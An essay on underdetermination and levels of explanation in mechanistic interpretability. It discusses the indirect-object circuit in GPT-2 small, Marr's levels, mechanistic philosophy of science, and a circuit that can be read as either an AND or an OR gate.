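# Levels of description and underdetermination in mechanistic interpretability

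## Circuits, behaviours and the question of a unique explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Nobody writes down the method those weights implement, so researchers must recover it after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

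A hypothesis can pass all its tests and still have a rival that would have passed them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, observe that interpretability researchers have mostly assumed that a behaviour has only one explanation. Judging whether the field's evidence supports only one requires some detail about the networks and the tests.

### What a transformer computes

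Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running total, one for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. If $x_i$ is the stream on entry to layer $i$, then, leaving aside some normalisation,

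$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of attention head $h$, and $\Delta_{\text{mlp}}$ is the contribution of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which reads the stream after the heads have added theirs. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable as the next token.

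Attention heads move information between positions. Each head does two separable things. One pair of its matrices determines how much weight the head gives to each earlier position; researchers say it "attends to" the positions with high weight. Another pair determines what the head writes at the current position, given what it reads from the positions it attends to. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress on them than on attention heads.

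### Circuits and the tests for them

Because contributions to the residual stream add up, researchers can draw a transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that, according to its discoverers, produces some behaviour. "Behaviour" here means the network's outputs over a stated set of inputs, scored by a stated measure. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have defined circuits under various assumptions and at different levels of granularity. Some use whole attention heads as nodes, while others use features, which are meaningful directions in the space of activations.

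Researchers test a circuit by ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. To measure how faithful a circuit is to the full network, they ablate everything outside it and compare the two scores on the behaviour. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising puts a state from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one to find which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse to find which states are necessary for it.

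Whether a behaviour needs a component, or a component suffices for it, depends on the rest of the network, which keeps running during the test. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, noising just one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who relied on that test would conclude that neither mattered.

### A worked example: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Predicting this name, the indirect object of the sentence, has become the standard task in circuit research. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by subtracting the other name's logit from the correct name's. The average difference was 3.56,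 and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

That percentage depends on the scoring. The correct name received only 49% of the probability on average, since the model also assigns probability to words that are not names in the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The gap could come from the prompts or the scoring rule, which is a reason to state both when describing "the" behaviour.

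Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step method: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, output the one that remains. They then worked backwards from the logits. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen later components, so that the measured effect does not include detours through other heads. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28.)

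| Class and number of heads | Main measurement | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (3) | From the second "John", attend to the first | Detect a repeated name |
| Previous token (2) | Attend to the token just before | Record that "John" came before |
| Induction (4) | From the second "John", attend to the token after the first | Signal where the first "John" stood |
| S-inhibition (4) | From the end, attend to the second "John"; patching them shifts the name movers' attention towards the first "John" | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
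| Name mover (3) | From the end, attend to "Mary" and raise her logit | Copy the remaining name |
| Negative name mover (2) | Lower the logits of names they attend to | Hedge against confident errors |
| Backup name mover (8) | Raise "Mary" more strongly after ablation of the name movers | Take over when the name movers fail |

The right-hand column lists functional readings, which are claims about what a component is doing, and some have more evidence behind them than others. Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads carefully. They built six sets of sentences, one for each way of combining a correct, random or inverted signal about the identity of the repeated name with a correct or inverted signal about the position of the first "John", and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 times a position term plus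 0.99 times a name term, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. So the heads carry both signals, and position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity does.

The label "name mover" goes further beyond the measurements behind it. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three heads would write if it attended perfectly to a name, and found that name among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This is strong evidence that the heads copy names. But the test used only names, so it doesn't show whether the heads specialise in names or copy whatever they attend to. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers also pushed the next-token prediction up or down, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the heads work beyond the original task.

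The label "backup" is less well supported. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now contributed more. They kept eight of these heads, using a 2% cut-off on effect size, and call the choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The paper describes one of the others as copying the repeated subject in the main text, but as attending to it and writing negatively in the appendix. Part of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which became less negative, and one of them began to raise the logit difference. The measurements establish that the network compensates, but not that these heads exist in order to compensate. For that, Wang and colleagues offer only the conjecture that training, which randomly switched parts of the network off, may have rewarded spare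 capacity.

The circuit as a whole also leaves room for more than one explanation. Wang and colleagues scored the full model by its average logit difference, and scored the circuit the same way with every head outside it set to its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The scores differed by 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score, so it would be preferred if faithfulness, measured by this gap, were the only criterion. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit's and model's scores to stay close when the same heads are removed from both, whichever heads those are. The larger circuit did better when the test removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the worst case found sets for which the scores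 differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. Neither circuit covers the MLPs, which were left intact in all these tests, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

### Two kinds of underdetermination

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, in which the evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The total rules out six oranges but is not enough to determine whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

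Contrastive underdetermination, the kind in the shopping example, occurs when more than one theory fits a body of evidence. It can be temporary. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, "choose the name that is not the subject" and "choose the name that occurs once" always give the same answer, so no score on those sentences can separate the two rules. Wang and colleagues then inserted a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, after which the subject rule still gives "Mary" but the occurs-once rule gives no answer. The model now preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, whereas with an extra mention of John the error rate was 0.4%. Repetition clearly matters to the model, as the circuit implied, but the subject rule still gives the model's answer in about three cases out of four, so the new evidence narrowed the possibilities without identifying a single rule.

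An easy way to avoid contrastive underdetermination is to believe only the observations. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, points out that this option is not a rival theory, because the challenge concerns competing accounts of what lies behind the phenomena. Likewise, a list of attention weights and logit changes is compatible with every reading of the name movers because it does not explain what they do.

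Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, so a failure shows that something in the bundle is false but not which part. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, posited an unseen planet, and found Neptune. The same move failed for Mercury, whose orbit was explained only later, by Einstein's theory. A circuit that scores badly under ablation raises the same problem. The circuit may be wrong, or the ablation method may be at fault. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the outputs of attention heads to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the heads' average output. Attention heads may also be the wrong units, since, as Sharkey and colleagues note, single heads often serve several unrelated purposes.

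Some philosophers think the contrastive worry gives little reason for doubt unless someone produces the rival explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher would ask for the alternative first and only then consider how far it threatens confidence in the accepted explanation. That seems a fair demand, and interpretability researchers are better placed to meet it than most scientists because they can run a network on any input, intervene on any part and, if the network is small enough, list every candidate explanation.

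### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions together fix its parameters uniquely. If $y = (a + b)x$, for example, data on $x$ and $y$ determine the sum $a + b$, but no amount of data determines $a$ alone. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if exactly one candidate satisfies stated criteria of validity. Identifiability therefore depends on both the evidence and the criteria, and stricter criteria can restore it.

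Two explanations must also conflict to count against identifiability. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same simplification strategy but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations that answer different kinds of question, such as what a system computes and which steps it takes, can both be true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubting that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how useful it is for causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

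### Three situations that look alike

Writers on the subject often cite one of the following as if it were another:

- One function, several mechanisms. A person might add numbers on a clock face by carrying digits, while a small transformer in a study that Sharkey and colleagues cite used Fourier transforms.
- One mechanism, several possible functions. Induction heads first drew attention for predicting that a sequence will repeat, but in the circuit of Wang and colleagues they signal where a name stood.
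- One network, several extracted circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each solve the indirect object task perfectly and overlap by only 4.1%.

Philosophers use the term multiple realisation when different mechanisms can perform the same function. It means that a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it, but it does not prevent researchers from identifying a particular network's method by looking inside. Outputs also help. Williams and colleagues recommend studying errors and edge cases, where different algorithms produce different results. A single model can also use different methods for different inputs, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging over such inputs can blend distinct mechanisms into one circuit.

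When one mechanism can be interpreted as having several functions, studying the mechanism in more detail may not show which interpretation is right, because all of them can be consistent with every weight and activation. The interpretations differ in which of the component's effects count as its function, and the evidence to decide between them may come from the rest of the network or from the range of inputs.

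Several circuits for the same task in one network are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues hold that the network contains many overlapping mechanisms, all at work in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. A sceptic could reply that an optimiser searching tens of thousands of connections will assemble subgraphs that can do the task but that the intact network never uses as units.

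Which of these situations holds in a given network is an empirical question. Whether the answer matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A researcher who only wants to predict GPT-2's answers on the original templates can use either rule and either circuit. The choice matters to an engineer who wants to stop the model from copying the name, because deleting the three name movers, the seemingly obvious repair, removes only 5% of the effect.

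## Levels of explanation and when two accounts conflict

Wang and colleagues gave two accounts of GPT-2 small, a three-step rule for choosing a name and a list of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Nobody treats these accounts as conflicting, because the heads are supposed to carry out the rule. "This head copies names" and "this head copies whatever it attends to" seem much more like competing accounts. People usually distinguish the two cases by saying that the rule and the heads belong to different levels. That is roughly right, but philosophers and neuroscientists use "level" in at least three senses, and what is true of levels in one sense can be false in another.

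### Marr's levels of analysis

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, sorted the questions one can ask about any information-processing system into three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers which representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers which physical parts carry them out. Marr illustrated the scheme with a cash register, an example that He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also use to explain it.

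The cash register takes prices $a$ and $b$ and computes their sum, $a + b$. Marr argued that addition is suitable because it meets three requirements. The bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, buying nothing should cost nothing, and a refund should cancel a purchase.

More than one algorithm can add two numbers, $a$ and $b$. A register could add column by column, starting with the units and carrying when a column passes nine, or it could start at $a$ and count up $b$ times. Either method can run on gears or on silicon. An observer can tell the two methods apart by their errors and timing. If the carry fails, the column method turns 27 + 35 into 52, whereas the counting method gives 61 if it skips one step. The counting method also takes longer as $b$ grows, while the column method slows down only when the numbers gain digits.

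Researchers have used Marr's scheme to sort methods for studying language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) pairs the computational level with computational modelling, the algorithmic level with cognitive psychology, and the implementation level with neuroscience. He et al. judge that interpretability research has concentrated on the implementation level, though some of it has begun to address the algorithmic level.

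A labelled circuit makes claims at two of Marr's levels. Its heads and connections belong to the implementation, and a label such as "detect a repeated name" belongs to the algorithm. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out that without interpretation, Marr's scheme fits a trained network only trivially, because the "representations" are vectors of activations and the "algorithm" is the entire calculation from input to output. Researchers can read the implementation directly from the computer, but they lack an interpreted account of the algorithm.

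### Levels of organisation

A different notion of level comes from philosophers who study mechanisms, mostly in biology. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from start to finish. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a less restrictive definition, now accepted by many, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition requires neither regularity nor a function, so a researcher can identify a mechanism before knowing what it is for.

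Levels of organisation relate parts to wholes. For Craver, a part is at a lower level than the whole if what it does contributes to what the whole does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the standard example from neuroscience, with synaptic transmission near the bottom, the spiking of neurons in between and memory near the top. These levels are local to a particular mechanism. An S-inhibition head is one level below the indirect object circuit, but there is no general answer to whether it is on the same level as a neuron in some other circuit. Researchers who explain a different behaviour will usually get different parts and a different hierarchy.

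Craver also proposed a test for what counts as a part, known as mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if:

1. it lies inside the system;
2. some intervention on the component's activity changes the behaviour;
3. some intervention on the behaviour changes the component's activity.

A neuroscientist might find that damage to a brain region impairs memory, and that the region becomes more active during a memory task. In GPT-2 small, patching the S-inhibition heads changes the logit difference, which meets the second condition. A researcher could check the third by switching from sentences with a repeated name to ones with three unrelated names and seeing whether the heads' outputs change.

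The third condition helps separate working parts from background conditions. Suppose an attention head wrote the same vector on every input. Zeroing it might disrupt later layers and damage the behaviour, but its activity would never vary with the task. Mean ablation partly makes the same distinction, because it leaves a constant contribution unchanged.

Mutual manipulability is only a sufficient condition for relevance, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver himself described relevant parts that fail it. The name movers nearly fail it, because other heads make up for most of their loss. A deeper objection is that a system's behaviour consists of what its parts do. Nobody can intervene on the behaviour without also intervening on the parts, so the third condition can't be an ordinary causal test.

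Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich answered in 2021 that a component is a causal link between the mechanism's input and its output, and that the experiments are evidence of such links. This account suits neural networks because a researcher can edit the prompt and record the component's activity, then edit the component and record the output. The researcher must still decide how large an effect a head needs to have to count as a component, since almost every head lies on some path from prompt to output. Wang and colleagues made such a decision when they set an arbitrary 2% cut-off for backup heads.

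### Levels of description

The philosopher Christian List (2019) treats levels more abstractly, in *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological*. Each level has its own set of possible states, and a map connects a finer level to a coarser one:

$$\sigma : \Omega_{\text{fine}} \to \Omega_{\text{coarse}}$$

The map assigns each fine state exactly one coarse state, and many fine states typically share the same one. Many arrangements of a gas's molecules give the same temperature, and a range of voltages in an electronic register all count as the same binary digit. The coarse state therefore cannot change unless the fine state does, but the fine state can change without changing the coarse state.

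Two descriptions can be at different levels even if neither describes a part of what the other describes. For example, "The repeated name is John" and a list of 768 numbers can both describe GPT-2 small's residual stream at one position, but the list is more fine-grained.

Only some coarse descriptions support predictions in their own terms. Let $f$ be the rule that takes a system from one fine state to the next. A coarse description has its own rule $g$ if, for every fine state $x$,

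$$\sigma(f(x)) = g(\sigma(x))$$

In words, coarsening the state and then applying $g$ gives the same result as applying $f$ and then coarsening. Take a machine that adds 7 to a number at each step. If $\sigma$ keeps only the last digit, the equation holds, because the last digit of the new number depends only on the last digit of the old one. If $\sigma$ keeps only the first digit, the equation fails, because 12 and 15 both start with 1 but become 19 and 22, which start with different digits. The first digit accurately describes the current number, but it is not enough to determine the first digit of the next one.

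### How the levels fit together

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, hold that levels of explanation in Marr's sense, levels of physical organisation and levels of abstraction are "orthogonal", so a choice of one does not settle the others. They state this in a footnote and an appendix without much argument, but the indirect object circuit bears them out. All of Marr's questions apply both to the network and to a single head inside it:

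| Object | What it computes | How | In which parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task | The name that should come next | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other | 26 heads, with the MLPs left intact |
| One S-inhibition head | A signal about the repeated name and its position | Attend to the second "John" and pass on information from there | The head's weight matrices |

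People probably conflate the two schemes because what the head computes is also a step in how the network does its task.

The levels are logically independent, but findings at one level can still bear on another. Vilas and colleagues themselves say that the choice of neural components limits which explanations are available at other levels. For example, a researcher who treats whole attention heads as the smallest units will struggle to find an algorithm whose variables are each spread across parts of several heads.

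Vilas and colleagues propose using these constraints to validate explanations at several levels together. Their running example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the network receives a subject and a relation and must return the attribute that makes the statement true. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then outputs the attribute with the highest combined score. Vilas and colleagues also add a level for the primitive operations from which the algorithm is built, which appeared in a 1976 paper by Marr and Tomaso Poggio but was dropped by later writers. Here the primitive is a key-value memory, in which one vector detects a pattern and its partner writes the associated information. The MLP layers are a plausible location for this memory.

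An account this specific makes checkable predictions. Some vectors in an MLP's first weight matrix should respond to the subject's tokens, and the corresponding vectors in the second matrix should promote the subject's attributes. Vilas and colleagues want such predictions to differ from those for an untrained network, and want researchers to check whether another plausible mechanism would yield the same predictions. They also call for severe tests, which the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false.

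Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating factual information in a GPT model's middle MLP layers did not show where an edit would change the fact. Vilas and colleagues treat this as a cautionary case and suggest that researchers may have given those layers the wrong role because nobody had spelled out the whole sequence of steps. Their guess is reasonable, but they don't test it.

### A test for conflict

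These distinctions suggest that two accounts are compatible if the states of one can be mapped to the states of the other and, under that mapping, both predict the same effects of interventions. They conflict if they predict different effects for the same target at the same level. The target includes the network, the range of inputs and the measure of behaviour.

In the three-step rule, the one variable that matters in the middle of the calculation is which name is repeated. In the account of the S-inhibition heads, the heads carry separate signals for the name's identity and its position. When both signals point to the same name, they map easily onto the rule's variable. Wang and colleagues' formula for the logit difference was roughly $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ and $n$ are $+1$ for a correct position or name signal and $-1$ for an inverted one. The formula gives 3.30 when both signals are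 correct and −3.30 when both are inverted. This matches the rule, in which changing the name that counts as repeated should reverse the answer.

If we invert the position signal and leave the name signal alone, the formula gives −1.32, so the model on average prefers the wrong name. The rule gives no prediction here because it cannot represent a repeated name that is John by identity and Mary by position. The two accounts are compatible on ordinary sentences, where the signals agree. A rule with two variables would also cover mixed interventions like this one.

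"Copies names" and "copies whatever it attends to" are conflicting accounts of the name mover heads because they give different answers to the same question. If we force one of these heads to attend to "store", the second account predicts a higher logit for "store" and the first does not. Wang and colleagues did not include such a case in their copying test.

Two accounts sometimes appear to conflict only because they describe different things. Davies and Khakzar discuss work by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed that applied Marr's levels to Deep Q-Networks, systems that learn which actions earn rewards. Hamrick and Mohamed treated the learning procedure as the algorithm, so a researcher who found a different algorithm inside the trained network would not be contradicting them.

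The test cannot yet settle whether many pairs of accounts conflict, because they sit at different levels and nobody has produced a map between them. Calling such accounts complementary assumes that a map would reconcile them, which nobody has shown. The map must also be restricted in some way, because a sufficiently contrived one could make almost any two accounts agree.

### What lesions missed in a microprocessor

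One way to test whether a method can recover an algorithm is to try it on a system whose design is already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience this way on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

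"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports what happened when transistors were removed, one at a time, from a simulated chip that ran three video games. About 1,560 of the removals stopped all three games from starting, and a similar number had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

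Jonas and Kording also recorded when every transistor switched on or off. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the pixel being drawn, much as a neuron in the visual system might seem tuned to brightness, but they learned little from this about what the transistors did. Another analysis reduced all the recordings to a few shared patterns. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. The patterns were real, but none of the results revealed the organisation that engineers know the chip has, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and control logic that decodes instructions.

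A gap between levels helps to explain the failure. The lesions removed parts at a very low level, while the measured behaviour, starting a game, was many levels higher. Adders and registers lie in between, but they were never treated as candidates. Mutual manipulability would not have helped much, because a transistor could pass the test for Donkey Kong, and so count as part of whatever starts the game, while its role remained unknown.

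A natural reply is that Jonas and Kording made the task needlessly hard, because a game is a complicated behaviour and permanently removing transistors is a crude intervention. If the chip instead ran a program that added two numbers, an experimenter could flip the carry into binary digit $k$ during a single addition. The sum should then change by exactly $2^k$, barring overflow. The experimenter would learn far more about an adder from a few such results than from thousands of lesions during Donkey Kong.

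The reply is right about the experiments, but researchers have to suspect that the chip adds with carries before they think to flip a carry. The better experiments therefore depend on a hypothesis about the algorithm, which favours Vilas and colleagues' advice to work on several levels together. For the same reason, the study is a poor argument against interventions in general. It shows what happens when researchers choose interventions without a good idea of what the parts might be computing.

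Work on image-recognition networks provides a more encouraging example. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study trained networks as life scientists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into simpler functions, assigning those functions to parts, and then trying to rebuild the capacity. Their case study is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team identified a curve-detecting circuit that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Its early neurons respond to simple edge-like patterns, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into curves.

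The team had to consider a rival reading, that the neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. Both readings describe the same neurons at the same level, but they predict different responses to artificial images of curves that belong to no familiar object. When the researchers tested such images, the neurons kept responding as the fill and colour changed, which favours the general reading. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, based on their account of the algorithm, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

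Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test. It is good evidence that the proposed algorithm can produce the responses, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses no other algorithm, because a hand-built network with a different design might also have matched the responses.

### Whether higher-level accounts explain by themselves

David Kaplan and Craver (2011) imply that the three-step rule needs the heads to count as an explanation, even if the two agree wherever the rule applies. They require the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between components. They call a model that only connects inputs to outputs a phenomenal model, which redescribes the behaviour without explaining it. On this view, the three-step rule began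 to explain GPT-2's answers only when Wang and colleagues tied its steps to heads.

A partial account can still be useful as a mechanism sketch, which identifies some of the parts and leaves gaps. These gaps are easy to overlook when a word like "encode" or "inhibit" stands in for the missing details. For example, labeling an attention head "S-inhibition" may name what it does without explaining how.

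According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Craver co-wrote, Kaplan and Craver require only that an explanation of how something works contain some information about its mechanism. Critics have often taken them to demand as much detail as possible, but idealised and abstract models can qualify. A law that ignores the mechanism may also explain an event by citing its cause, as when someone says that a balloon expanded because it got warmer. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) objects that the requirement may still be too strict for computational neuroscience, because it seems to involve a fairly direct correspondence between parts of the model and parts of the target. Its example is a neural network that mirrors the broad stages of visual processing in the brain.

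James Woodward, who analyses causation in terms of interventions, gives the most precise defence of higher-level explanation. Let $X$ be the higher-level variables, $Y$ the lower-level details and $E$ the effect to be explained. The details are conditionally irrelevant if changing $Y$ while holding $X$ fixed would never alter $E$. An explanation in terms of $X$ then omits nothing that matters to $E$. For example, a gas's pressure depends on its molecules, but once its temperature, volume and quantity are fixed, it makes almost no difference which molecule is moving at which speed.

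Angela Potochnik defends higher-level explanations on other grounds. She holds that an explanation picks out a causal pattern, and that the choice of pattern depends on what the inquirer wants to know, so neither higher nor lower levels are better by default. She and Brian McGill have also argued that talk of levels misdescribes the messy relations scientists find.

For neural networks, Woodward's position is closer to Kaplan and Craver's than it looks. To test whether details are conditionally irrelevant, a researcher must hold the higher-level variable fixed while changing the details. That requires knowing which internal states correspond to the variable, which is close to the mapping that Kaplan and Craver demand. In GPT-2, the researcher would vary everything about the S-inhibition heads' outputs except the two signals and see whether the logit difference changes. The 7% average error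 of Wang and colleagues' formula is encouraging, but details that matter for particular sentences may not show up in an average.

They still disagree about rules that rest on behaviour alone. Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Knowing that the label caused the error is enough to prevent it by removing the label, but doesn't explain why written words should override the sight of an apple. Researchers made progress on that question when they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

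### Explanatory pluralism

Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of mechanisms for what they call explanatory pluralism, the idea that understanding a complex system often takes several models that serve different aims and do not reduce to one another. For example, a neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic, and the lower-level one is no more real than the other.

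Pluralism makes the test for conflict harder to apply in one respect. The philosopher Eric Hochstein points out that scientists' models of a single mechanism contradict one another because they rest on different idealisations. If two models were compatible only when every statement in both was true, few pairs would pass. Comparing what the models predict about interventions, within the range where each is meant to apply, avoids that problem. It also prevents people from using pluralism to excuse a real conflict. If two accounts describe a name mover at the same level but make different predictions about "store", they can't both be right, even if the people who hold them have different aims.

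Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, seem less open to pluralism. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and they restrict mechanistic interpretability to explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what is really in the model. This contradicts pluralism only if a network contains a single such explanation. If it could contain one at each of several levels, with maps between them, the two views would differ mostly in emphasis.

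*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, classifies explanations more finely, by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to in-context learning and grokking. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Grokking occurs when a network that has already fitted its training examples learns to handle new ones much later in training.

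Temporal scope and scope of generalisation are useful additions because neither Marr's levels nor levels of organisation capture them. An account of how a network's weights change during grokking and an account of the algorithm in the finished network cover different periods, so evidence for one need not count against the other. Similarly, the claim that one network adds by method A is compatible with the claim that another adds by method B, but the claim that all networks of this kind add by method A is false if even one of them uses method B instead.

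## What fixes the function of a part

Two accounts of a component conflict if they predict different effects for the same intervention. Some pairs of accounts agree about everything the component does on its own and differ only in how they describe it, so no experiment confined to the component can distinguish them. Philosophers of computation have studied the simplest cases, in which the same electronic circuit can be described as either of two logic gates.

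### One circuit, two logic gates

A logic gate takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. In 2001 the philosopher Oron Shagrir devised a circuit that could be described as either. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes a version that runs on 1 to 6 volts. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise.

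| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–2 V) | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low | Middle (3–4 V) | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High (5–6 V) | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle | Low | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Middle | Middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle | High | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
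| High | Low | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Middle | Middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The fourth column matches an AND gate and the fifth matches an OR gate. Higher voltages count as 1 in both columns, and only the cut-off differs.

A coarse description has a rule of its own if the coarse inputs always determine the coarse output, and both of these descriptions pass that test. If we number the voltage ranges 0, 1 and 2, the circuit outputs the median of $a$, $b$ and 1, and

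$$\operatorname{median}(a,b,1)\ge 2 \iff a\ge 2 \text{ and } b\ge 2$$

$$\operatorname{median}(a,b,1)\ge 1 \iff a\ge 1 \text{ or } b\ge 1$$

The only other way to divide three ranges into two groups is to put low and high together. This grouping fails because two low inputs give a low output, while a low and a high input give a middle one, even though the coarse inputs are the same. So the test rules out one grouping but leaves two, along with the original three-valued description.

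The next component can determine which function the circuit has. Suppose the circuit feeds a switch that turns on above 4.5 volts. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, and the switch turns on only when both of the circuit's inputs are high. Nothing after the switch depends on whether an input was low or middle, so the circuit works as an AND gate. If the switch instead turned on above 2.5 volts, the circuit would work as an OR gate.

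If the next component preserves all three ranges, it doesn't settle which function the circuit computes. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf attach the circuit to a robotic arm, which swings less than 45 degrees for a low output, between 45 and 90 degrees for a middle one, and further for a high one. The circuit computes OR if any swing above 45 degrees counts as a movement, and AND if only a swing above 90 degrees counts. Recording every voltage and angle would not show which of the two it computes.

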